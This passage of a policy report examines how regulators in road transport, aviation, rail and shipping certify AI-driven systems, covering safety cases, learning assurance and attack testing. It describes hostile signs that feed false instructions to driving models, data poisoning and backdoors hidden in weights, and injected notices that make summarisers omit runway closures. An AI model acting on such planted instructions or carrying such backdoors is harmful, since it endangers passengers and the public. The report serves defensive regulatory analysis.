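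Whether a hostile sign counts in the safety assessment could depend on how the vehicle is compared with human drivers. Crash rates contain almost no information about such signs, but a direct comparison with a careful driver gives a clear answer, because that driver would not follow a poster's instruction to drive at a pedestrian. An authority that wants the safety case to cover attacks should therefore ask how a careful human would respond to the same sign.

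### Fewer fixed tests and more judgement

In March 2026, a representative of Japan told WP.29 that the drafts relied more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The law firm Sidley also notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that there is no single clear-cut performance measure.

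If regulators published fifty test scenes, developers could train their models on those scenes without making them safer elsewhere. A safety case avoids this problem and lets an authority ask about a new attack without waiting for the rules to be amended. However, it gives the authority no agreed threshold for refusing approval. If a manufacturer reports that an optimised sign misleads its model in 5% of encounters, one authority might accept the argument that a guard will stop the car, and another might reject it.

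Under the 1958 Agreement, such a disagreement affects other countries, because they recognise the first authority's approval. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether certain powers of approval authorities in Regulation 185 also applied to countries that receive an approved vehicle. The United Kingdom replied that they applied only to the authority that grants the approval. A manufacturer could therefore benefit from applying to an authority with little experience of attacks on AI.

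A UK paper of September 2026 found further inconsistencies in Regulation 185. Some requirements have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa, while in other cases the wording of the two differs. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UK asked whether to keep, simplify or remove the assessment section. Until regulators settle this, two technical services could check different things when assessing the same car under the regulation.

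A separate guidance and interpretation document should reduce such differences by explaining each requirement and giving examples of suitable evidence. Its draft also covers the credibility of simulations. Experts worked through nearly 60 requested changes in July 2026. In September they sent the revised text to WP.29 for discussion in November, with possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). On this schedule, Regulation 185 could enter into force about two months before the guidance is final.

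### What the new rules require on AI and attacks

*UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a post on the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, lists cybersecurity and software-update capabilities among the technical requirements of the new rules. It also describes an audit to check that the manufacturer's scenario analysis covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. Whether a hostile sign counts as foreseeable is open to argument. An authority has a good case for including it, because researchers have published successful tests of such attacks on small robots and printing a sign costs very little. A manufacturer could point out, however, that nobody has documented such an attack on a public road.

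Regulators have yet to decide whether end-to-end AI needs its own requirements. In October 2026, Japan named three concerns about driving systems that consist of a single AI model: outsiders can see little of how the model decides, its behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed that regulators identify the main issues, then discuss possible requirements, and then amend the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, experts must deliver a first round of proposals for the next phase of both regulations by January 2028 and final proposals by January 2029. Manufacturers will probably seek approval for cars with generative planners before then.

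Some carmakers buy a complete ADS from a supplier. The UK and its approval authority have considered letting suppliers get separate approval for an ADS, as they already can for lights and tyres. An authority could then audit the supplier once instead of repeating the work for every car. But the UK paper warns that companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could become unclear. For example, if a supplier trains a model and a carmaker distils it into a smaller one, the supplier holds the training records but only the carmaker can test the model that drives the car, so neither alone has enough evidence to rule out a backdoor.

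Monitoring vehicles in service could reveal an attack that earlier tests missed, if the attack affects something the manufacturer measures. The European Commission has presented research on indicators that warn of danger before a crash, based on a US dataset of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When driving was ranked by distance to the vehicle ahead, a random crash ranked as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. But a car that follows a false road-closure sign into an empty street keeps a normal distance from other traffic. To detect that attack, the operator has to look for unexplained detours that begin at the same place.

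After an incident, investigators would need the camera images and any text the model read or produced. A recorder that stored only speed, braking and the status of the ADS would show that the car turned, but not that it did so because of a sign. Before approval, an authority can check whether the recorded data is sufficient by staging a harmless false sign on a test track and asking an engineer who did not see the test to explain the car's behaviour from that data.

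The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the new rules. But in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, its advocacy director called them the start of an evolving framework rather than the "definitive validation" of the technology.

### The UN working group on AI

The UK and Germany proposed a UN working group on AI in March 2025 because manufacturers were presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions. According to the proposal, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), approval authorities and technical services "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how companies develop such AI. For example, an auditor may know how to check a brake system's wiring but not how many poisoned images could go unnoticed in a dataset.

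The original plan was to review the literature and write guidance on best practice within about a year. In March 2026, WP.29 changed this to a "reference document" with guiding questions and answers. The European Commission doubted that the revised task would still meet the needs of several countries. Sweden supported it but said someone would eventually have to clarify how authorities and technical services should assess AI, the problem the group was created to address.

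By April 2026, the group had a catalogue of 23 risks. According to GlobalAutoRegs, these cover the specification of an AI system, the design and training of the model, its data, its testing and its use on the road. The catalogue includes data poisoning, black-box behaviour and insufficient test coverage, and refers to ISO/PAS 8800 and other documents for ways to manage the risks. The UK suggested adding organisational risks, such as poor control of AI suppliers and a lack of independence between the people who develop a model and those who verify it.

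A list of risks helps an auditor choose questions but gives no criteria for judging the answers. Asked about data poisoning, a manufacturer could answer that it inspected 100 random training examples, but a sample that small would probably miss rare poisoned data. To judge that answer, the auditor needs to know what the sample can detect and how little poisoned data can plant a backdoor in that type of model.

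The AI informal group's reference document was still unfinished in June 2026, and WP.29 gave the group another year, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026). The draft presented that month is narrower than earlier versions because experts had limited its use cases to driving functions. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, it draws on ISO 21448 and Regulations 155 and 156, among other sources. The chairs have since proposed a revision to correct structural shortcomings, and the formal version is due in June 2027. Because it will not be a regulation, it won't require manufacturers to run any particular attack test.

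### How the EU's AI Act treats vehicles

The EU's AI Act names the attacks that Regulation 155's list leaves out. It requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable measures against data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model fail. But most of the Act does not apply directly to cars, which already have their own approval laws. Instead, the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components in vehicles.

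A carmaker applies for vehicle approval and does not submit its driving model to a separate assessment under the AI Act. Protection against poisoned data or adversarial images therefore depends on how far the Commission incorporates the Act's requirements into vehicle law. This arrangement avoids two approvals for the same car but delays the more specific requirements.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own rules for approving the ADSs of fully automated vehicles. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation 185 to its approval system. If it does, the Commission could at the same time require evidence on the attacks the AI Act names.

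### What US regulators require and plan

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal safety rule for automated driving systems (ADSs) is in force. The existing standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has examined 81 of them to see how they apply to new vehicle designs, particularly those with ADSs. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) concerns problems such as how a manufacturer can demonstrate compliance in an unconventional vehicle, not whether a model drives safely.

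Companies must report certain incidents involving ADSs or driver assistance. In 2026, NHTSA sought to renew this requirement for three years, with less paperwork and more focus on safety-critical information. These reports made the independent study of Waymo's crashes possible, but companies file them after release, and an attack that only causes a detour might not appear in them.

The US vote for the Global Technical Regulation could eventually lead to binding rules, but it commits the United States only to considering the template and does not oblige it to require a safety case. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country in the agreement is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of an established regulation. A country that decides it cannot do so has to explain why in writing.

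NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on ADSs. It opened a public consultation on 31 July 2026 and will accept comments for a year. The fifteen possible chapters include ones on safety cases, advanced testing methods, remote assistance, road works and encounters with emergency responders. None is specifically about cybersecurity or attacks on AI, although NHTSA could cover these in the chapters on safety cases or testing.

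Another US agency, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) at the standards institute NIST, is building a testbed and a public dataset of difficult and adversarial traffic conditions to address this gap. NCCoE's *Autonomous Vehicle Vision* describes plans to measure how physically possible attacks change a vehicle's perception, its predictions of movement and its decisions. Measuring the effect on decisions would be more useful than counting misread signs. The project's status is "Preparing Draft", and its guidelines will first appear as white papers for public comment. For now, neither agency gives manufacturers a finished method for testing a driving model against hostile signs.

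### A short safety case about misleading signs

HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), on low-speed automated vehicles, says that a safety case report must contain evidence from safety analysis, testing and management systems, and an argument that the evidence, taken together, is complete enough to support the claims. HORIBA MIRA proposes one report from the manufacturer about the vehicle and another from the operator about its deployment.

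Suppose a manufacturer wants approval to run a robotaxi that uses a vision-language-action model (VLA) on city streets with speed limits of up to 50 km/h. It might claim that if someone puts up a printed sign with false instructions, the car will start a dangerous manoeuvre in fewer than 1% of encounters. Under the threat model, the attacker can choose any text and prepare it using public models, but cannot touch the car or query its private model.

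The next table divides the claim into parts and compares the evidence each part needs with what researchers and companies have published.

| Supporting claim | Evidence needed | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely follows false instructions | An optimised search tested on the production model, with harmless signs as controls | Tests on general-purpose models, with success rates above 80% for some |
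| Printed signs do not work better than the search suggests | Track tests of a full-size car at several speeds, distances and angles | Tests on small robots |
| A guard blocks the dangerous paths that remain | Guard tests in the scenes where a sign misled the model | No miss rates from the companies discussed here |
| The car still obeys genuine temporary signs | Error rates for closures and directions at road works | Individual examples |
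| The result holds after each update | Repeated tests of the new version | No public results |

A manufacturer may have private results that fill some of these gaps, and the authority should ask to see them.

The number of tests follows from the same calculation as for road mileage. If the car meets the strongest known signs in *n* independent encounters without a dangerous manoeuvre, the claim of less than 1% has 95% confidence when

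0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This requires 299 encounters on different streets, in different light and from different angles. Testing 299 random signs would not be enough, because an attacker will choose the most effective one.

The manufacturer could also test the model and its guard separately. Suppose the model follows the sign in 60 of 300 encounters, or 20%. The upper end of the 95% interval is about 25%, so the guard may miss at most 4% of the resulting dangerous paths to keep the overall rate below 1%. To show this with 95% confidence, the guard has to block at least 74 such paths in a row. The first test produced only 60, so the manufacturer would need more encounters in which the sign misleads the model.

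Even a successful result might not justify approval. If 500 robotaxis pass the sign every day, a failure rate just below 1% would mean almost five dangerous manoeuvres a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.01%, or one every 20 days, would take about 30,000 encounters without a failure. That is possible in simulation but hardly on a test track, so the manufacturer would also have to show that the simulated camera captures the text on a sign as a real camera does.

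The operator can limit the damage by finding the sign quickly. Its part of the safety case might claim that staff will notice when several cars behave strangely at one place and will have the fleet avoiding that place within ten minutes. The operator would have to test this claim with staged incidents, including some at night and some during a large event, when its staff are already busy.

The claim also leaves out signs that cause manoeuvres harmless for a single car, such as a detour. These signs need a separate claim, with evidence from a simulated test of the whole fleet.

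## Certification and trials in aviation, rail and shipping

Aircraft, trains and ships have their own safety authorities and standards, most of them older than generative models. The published uses of generative models in aviation, rail and shipping are mainly experiments, offline tools and assistants that advise a person. The success rate of an attack on a car or a small robot is a poor guide to the risk in these settings, because an attacker would need different inputs, such as a text message to a cockpit or a false flag on a boat.

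### How the risk differs between modes

*Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a US Department of Transportation white paper written with NASA, sorts AI components by role. A supporting component, such as an entertainment system, has nothing to do with the journey itself. A functional component helps complete the journey but does not affect safety. A safety-critical component can directly cause harm if it fails.

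A language model's role can change without any change to its software. If it summarises maintenance reports so that a manager can order spare parts, its role is functional. It becomes safety-critical, and needs much stronger evidence, when a mechanic relies on the summary to decide whether a brake is fit for use.

Yu and colleagues calculate risk as the probability of a failure multiplied by its severity. A developer can lower the severity by giving the AI less responsibility, or lower the probability by simplifying its surroundings. Trains run on their own tracks, for example, and an aircraft could use an AI system only at airports for which the developer has training data. Suppose a landing aid fails in 1 of 10,000 approaches at those airports and in 1 of 500 elsewhere. If a tenth of its approaches are elsewhere, it fails about once in 3,400 approaches, so the restriction would remove about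 two thirds of the failures. The restriction doesn't help against an attacker who can reach the landing aid at one of the permitted airports.

The white paper is an introduction to these methods and does not bind any authority. According to the paper, the probability of failure is hard to estimate because many hazards come from situations missing from the training data, and there is currently no way to be confident that an analysis has found every hazard.

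According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally gets involved early in the development of a safety system, while the road safety regulator NHTSA more often joins near the end. Early involvement matters for learned models because the authority can ask for records of the training data while the developer is still collecting it. The National Academies add that existing tools for approving safety software may be adequate for some types of machine learning but not for generative components.

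### Why tracing requirements to code doesn't work

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires developers to link each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it. For example, if an aircraft must sound an alert when it comes within 300 feet of its selected altitude, a programmer writes a comparison of two numbers, and testers try 299, 300 and 301 feet. A reviewer can trace the requirement to its code and tests, and trace them back to the requirement. Developers must justify or remove any code that no requirement explains.

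The program that runs a language model is fairly short and mostly multiplies and adds numbers. A reviewer can trace it to the requirement that it do this arithmetic correctly. But the model's behaviour comes from billions of learned weights, and no identifiable group of them corresponds to "warn the pilot about a closed runway". A single question can run nearly every line of the program, so testers learn almost nothing about the answers by measuring how much of the code their tests have run. A backdoor would also pass the review, because it changes only the weights.

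Yu and colleagues explain that engineers often consider the failure rate of ordinary software impossible to quantify, because its failures come from design errors and not from wear or chance. Authorities therefore rely on a rigorous development process. Testers can measure a learned model's error rate, but that rate applies only to inputs like those in the test, and the traditional evidence about the development process is missing.

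The National Academies compare an error rate of 5% on ImageNet, an image recognition test, with failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for critical subsystems, and consider the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. However, ImageNet errors are counted per image, while safety standards usually count failures per hour. A camera system that classifies ten images a second makes 36,000 classifications an hour, which would widen the gap if every error were dangerous. Combining several images or sensors would narrow it, because one wrong classification would then seldom cause a failure. The comparison shows that a single network is not enough, but not how far a complete system falls short.

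### What EASA proposes for aircraft and air traffic control

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) divides AI into four levels by how much a person delegates to it. The language model uses in the table are hypothetical.

| Level | What the AI does | Possible use of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorting old incident reports for an archive |
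| 1 | Helps a person understand a situation or decide | Summarising runway notices for a pilot |
| 2 | Acts or decides under human oversight | Sending routine messages to aircraft while a controller watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Choosing a drone's route |

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). It wrote them in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which apply to aviation through the sector's own safety law, much as with cars. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications cover Levels 1 and 2 and supervised and unsupervised machine learning, leaving generative AI for a later extension. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

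EASA's non-binding guidance goes further. The draft that EASA (2026) released for comment in June adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, reports that the guidance also covers large language models but strictly limits how critical their tasks may be. A company that wants to put a language model in a cockpit can therefore work from draft guidance, but there is no finished European specification for generative AI.

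EASA's guidance replaces part of the traditional traceability with **learning assurance**, which is evidence about the data and the training. The developer sets requirements for the data, checks that the data meets them, trains the model and tests it on new examples. The developer then turns the model into software for the aircraft's computer and checks that it still behaves the same way. EASA also expects robustness tests, control over changes and monitoring in service.

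A company that buys a general-purpose language model would struggle to provide this evidence, because it usually cannot inspect the training data. Limiting such models to less critical tasks is sensible, but the limit has to apply to how people actually use the output. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

The guidance also gives the operational design domain (ODD) a new purpose. Because nobody can trace an output to a rule, the developer shows that the output occurred in conditions the system was designed for. This works best for systems with measurable inputs, such as distance and speed, which have units and limits. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) defines a detailed ODD for a collision-avoidance system of this kind, which uses neural networks to compress its data.

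Text has no comparable limits. A notice written to make a model omit a closed runway from its summary can fall entirely within the operational design domain (ODD), just as a hostile road sign can. The ODD is therefore a weak substitute for traceability when an attacker can write the model's input.

Two other ideas in the guidance need similar care. The first is a credit that could lower the required level of assurance by one step for AI that makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. For example, an assistant that prevents ten incidents a year and causes two makes normal service safer, but an attacker who can trigger its errors at will could make it cause more incidents than it prevents. The developer should therefore have to show that the assistant resists attack before receiving the credit.

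The second is "shadow operations", in which the AI runs alongside real traffic to gather data. If its output does not affect the traffic, the test is open-loop and cannot show what would happen if pilots or controllers followed the AI's advice.

### Whether aviation rules require an attack on the model

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the guidance requires a security assessment for every AI application, however minor. EASA also suggests that authorities ask how an operator will detect cyber threats and misuse after deployment. Its September 2026 overview doesn't specify how strong the developer's test attacks must be or what success rate would be acceptable.

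Europe's binding rules on aviation security, known as Part-IS, apply to organisations. Jones Day's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity* explains that they require companies to run an information security management system, and EASA gives their start dates as October 2025 and February 2026. As with carmakers, a company might test its language model against hostile messages only if its own risk analysis identified that threat. EASA lists Part-IS among the regulations related to its work on AI rules, so it could connect the two more explicitly.

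CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard for all sectors, is more specific about attacks. It names poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples, and is meant to provide objective criteria for judging whether a defence is adequate. Its listed publication date is January 2027. An aviation authority could use those criteria, but the standard alone would not make an aircraft test compulsory.

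A tester could give an assistant that summarises flight notices three versions of the same briefing: the original, one with a harmless extra notice, and one with the most effective hostile notice that a search has found. If the assistant omits a runway closure in 2%, 3% and 40% of cases respectively, the hostile wording accounts for about 37 percentage points of the omission rate. The tester should then repeat the exercise with pilots, who may notice some of the omissions.

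Offline tools also need evidence that their output is reliable. *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (2025) proposes using language models to handle the many documents needed to certify an aircraft. Under the approach EASA describes, such a tool may need no separate qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output. If engineers rely on a list of requirements it produces without checking, they need evidence that the tool is reliable enough for the risk involved. Checking only the items on the list would not be enough, because the dangerous error may be a requirement the model left out.

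### The FAA's roadmap and the joint industry standard

The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in July 2024. The roadmap, which is not a certification rule, recommends starting with lower-risk uses. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service and can go through approval as one version, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing and needs continuous assurance.

A language model with fixed weights counts as learned AI, but its behaviour can still change if the operator edits its standing instructions or the documents it uses. An approval would therefore have to cover those texts as well as the weights. Otherwise, an operator could change the output a pilot receives without submitting a new version.

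EUROCAE and SAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, have been developing a joint process standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. Authorities often accept compliance with such standards as evidence for certification. The work has concentrated on models that developers train on labelled examples before use. Language models first learn by predicting missing or next words in very large collections of text, so the planned checks on labelled data would cover only part of their training.

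### A language model that separates aircraft

*Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning* (Andriuškevičius and Sun, 2024) describes a more ambitious use, with no human controller involved. The researchers connected language models to an air traffic simulator and gave them the task of resolving imminent conflicts, in which aircraft would otherwise come too close to each other. The models could look up information about the aircraft, send them commands, and consult a library of lessons from earlier simulations.

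The best configuration resolved all but one of 120 conflicts, some involving four aircraft, for a failure rate of 0.8% (95% interval roughly 0.1% to 4.6%). The true rate may be higher, because the researchers compared several configurations and this figure is for the best one. At the measured rate, the model would leave between one and two conflicts unresolved every day in a control centre that had 200 such conflicts a day.

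This result is good for an experiment but far from sufficient for control without human supervision. The experiment also covered only accidental failures in simulated traffic and did not test forged messages or false aircraft positions. A controller who received the model's proposals as advice could reject a bad one, given enough time to check it. A trial with controllers should therefore record how often they accept deliberately wrong proposals, especially when traffic is heavy.

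### Rail: strict rules for signalling, little room for learned software

Railways distinguish between systems that keep trains apart and systems that help staff run the service. Signalling equipment prevents two trains from receiving conflicting routes, and automatic train protection can brake a train that passes a stop signal. The National Academies name IEC 62425 as the safety standard for railway signalling electronics. EN 50128 is the established European software standard, and its successor, EN 50716, appeared in 2023.

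Authorities expect a safety case supported by analysis, tests and a controlled development process. The standards grade functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 for the least critical to 4 for the most critical. At SIL 4, a continuously operating function may have no more than about one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Some safety standards explicitly forbid certain uses of machine learning, according to the National Academies. The general standard IEC 61508, the basis for many sector standards, lists using AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above.

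The generator that redraws train scenes at night or in snow is an offline test tool. A more likely operational use of a generative model is a language model that advises a dispatcher. If it suggested a route that conflicted with another train, conventional signalling would block the route, acting as an independent monitor of a kind that road vehicles often lack. But signalling would not block an unnecessary order to hold twenty trains. If the railway protects track workers through spoken procedures, signalling also might not detect that the model had wrongly summarised a radio call as saying the workers had left the track. A trial should concentrate on these errors, which signalling cannot be relied on to catch.

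The European specification CLC/TS 50701 applies cybersecurity methods from industrial control systems to railways. Engineers divide the network into zones and control the connections between them. This can keep an intruder away from the signalling computers, but it does not stop a misleading message from reaching the dispatcher's AI assistant over a radio channel it is supposed to use.

### Ships: a voluntary code and a trial in a harbour

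The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been writing a code for ships with varying degrees of autonomy. Under its 2025 timetable, a voluntary code was due in May 2026 and a mandatory one would take effect in January 2032. Until a mandatory code applies, much depends on the ship's flag state (the country that registers it) and the terms that state sets for a trial.

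*Foundation Models on the Bridge* (2025) tests a vision-language model (VLM) for a task in the draft code. An autonomous vessel that leaves its ODD has to alert an operator and start a fallback manoeuvre, which the operator can override. Other software generates possible fallback paths that stay on navigable water, and the VLM uses the camera image to select one or keep the vessel in place. It might, for instance, recognise a flag that warns of divers, which a conventional obstacle detector would treat as irrelevant.

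The researchers used 40 harbour scenes and ran the whole sequence, from alert to handover, on a real vessel. In scenes with a fire, the VLM's choices kept the vessel further from the danger. Models that answered within ten seconds showed most of the understanding that slower ones did. At 10 knots, a ship travels about 51 metres in ten seconds, which may be acceptable in open water but not beside a quay.

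Forty scenes are too few to establish a low failure rate, because a model that chose correctly in all of them could still have a true failure rate as high as 7%. Restricting the model to navigable paths prevents some of the worst choices, but an attacker with a false diving flag might still make the vessel stop in a busy channel. A security trial could show the model genuine flags, false flags and harmless cloth of the same colours, and measure how often it stops unnecessarily and how often it ignores real divers.

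Existing maritime security rules would not automatically lead to such a trial. Since July 2024, the main classification societies, which inspect ships against technical standards, have required newly ordered ships to have cyber-resilient computer systems and networks. These requirements cover matters such as unauthorised access and recovery after an attack, so the flag state or classification society would have to request a test with false flags separately.
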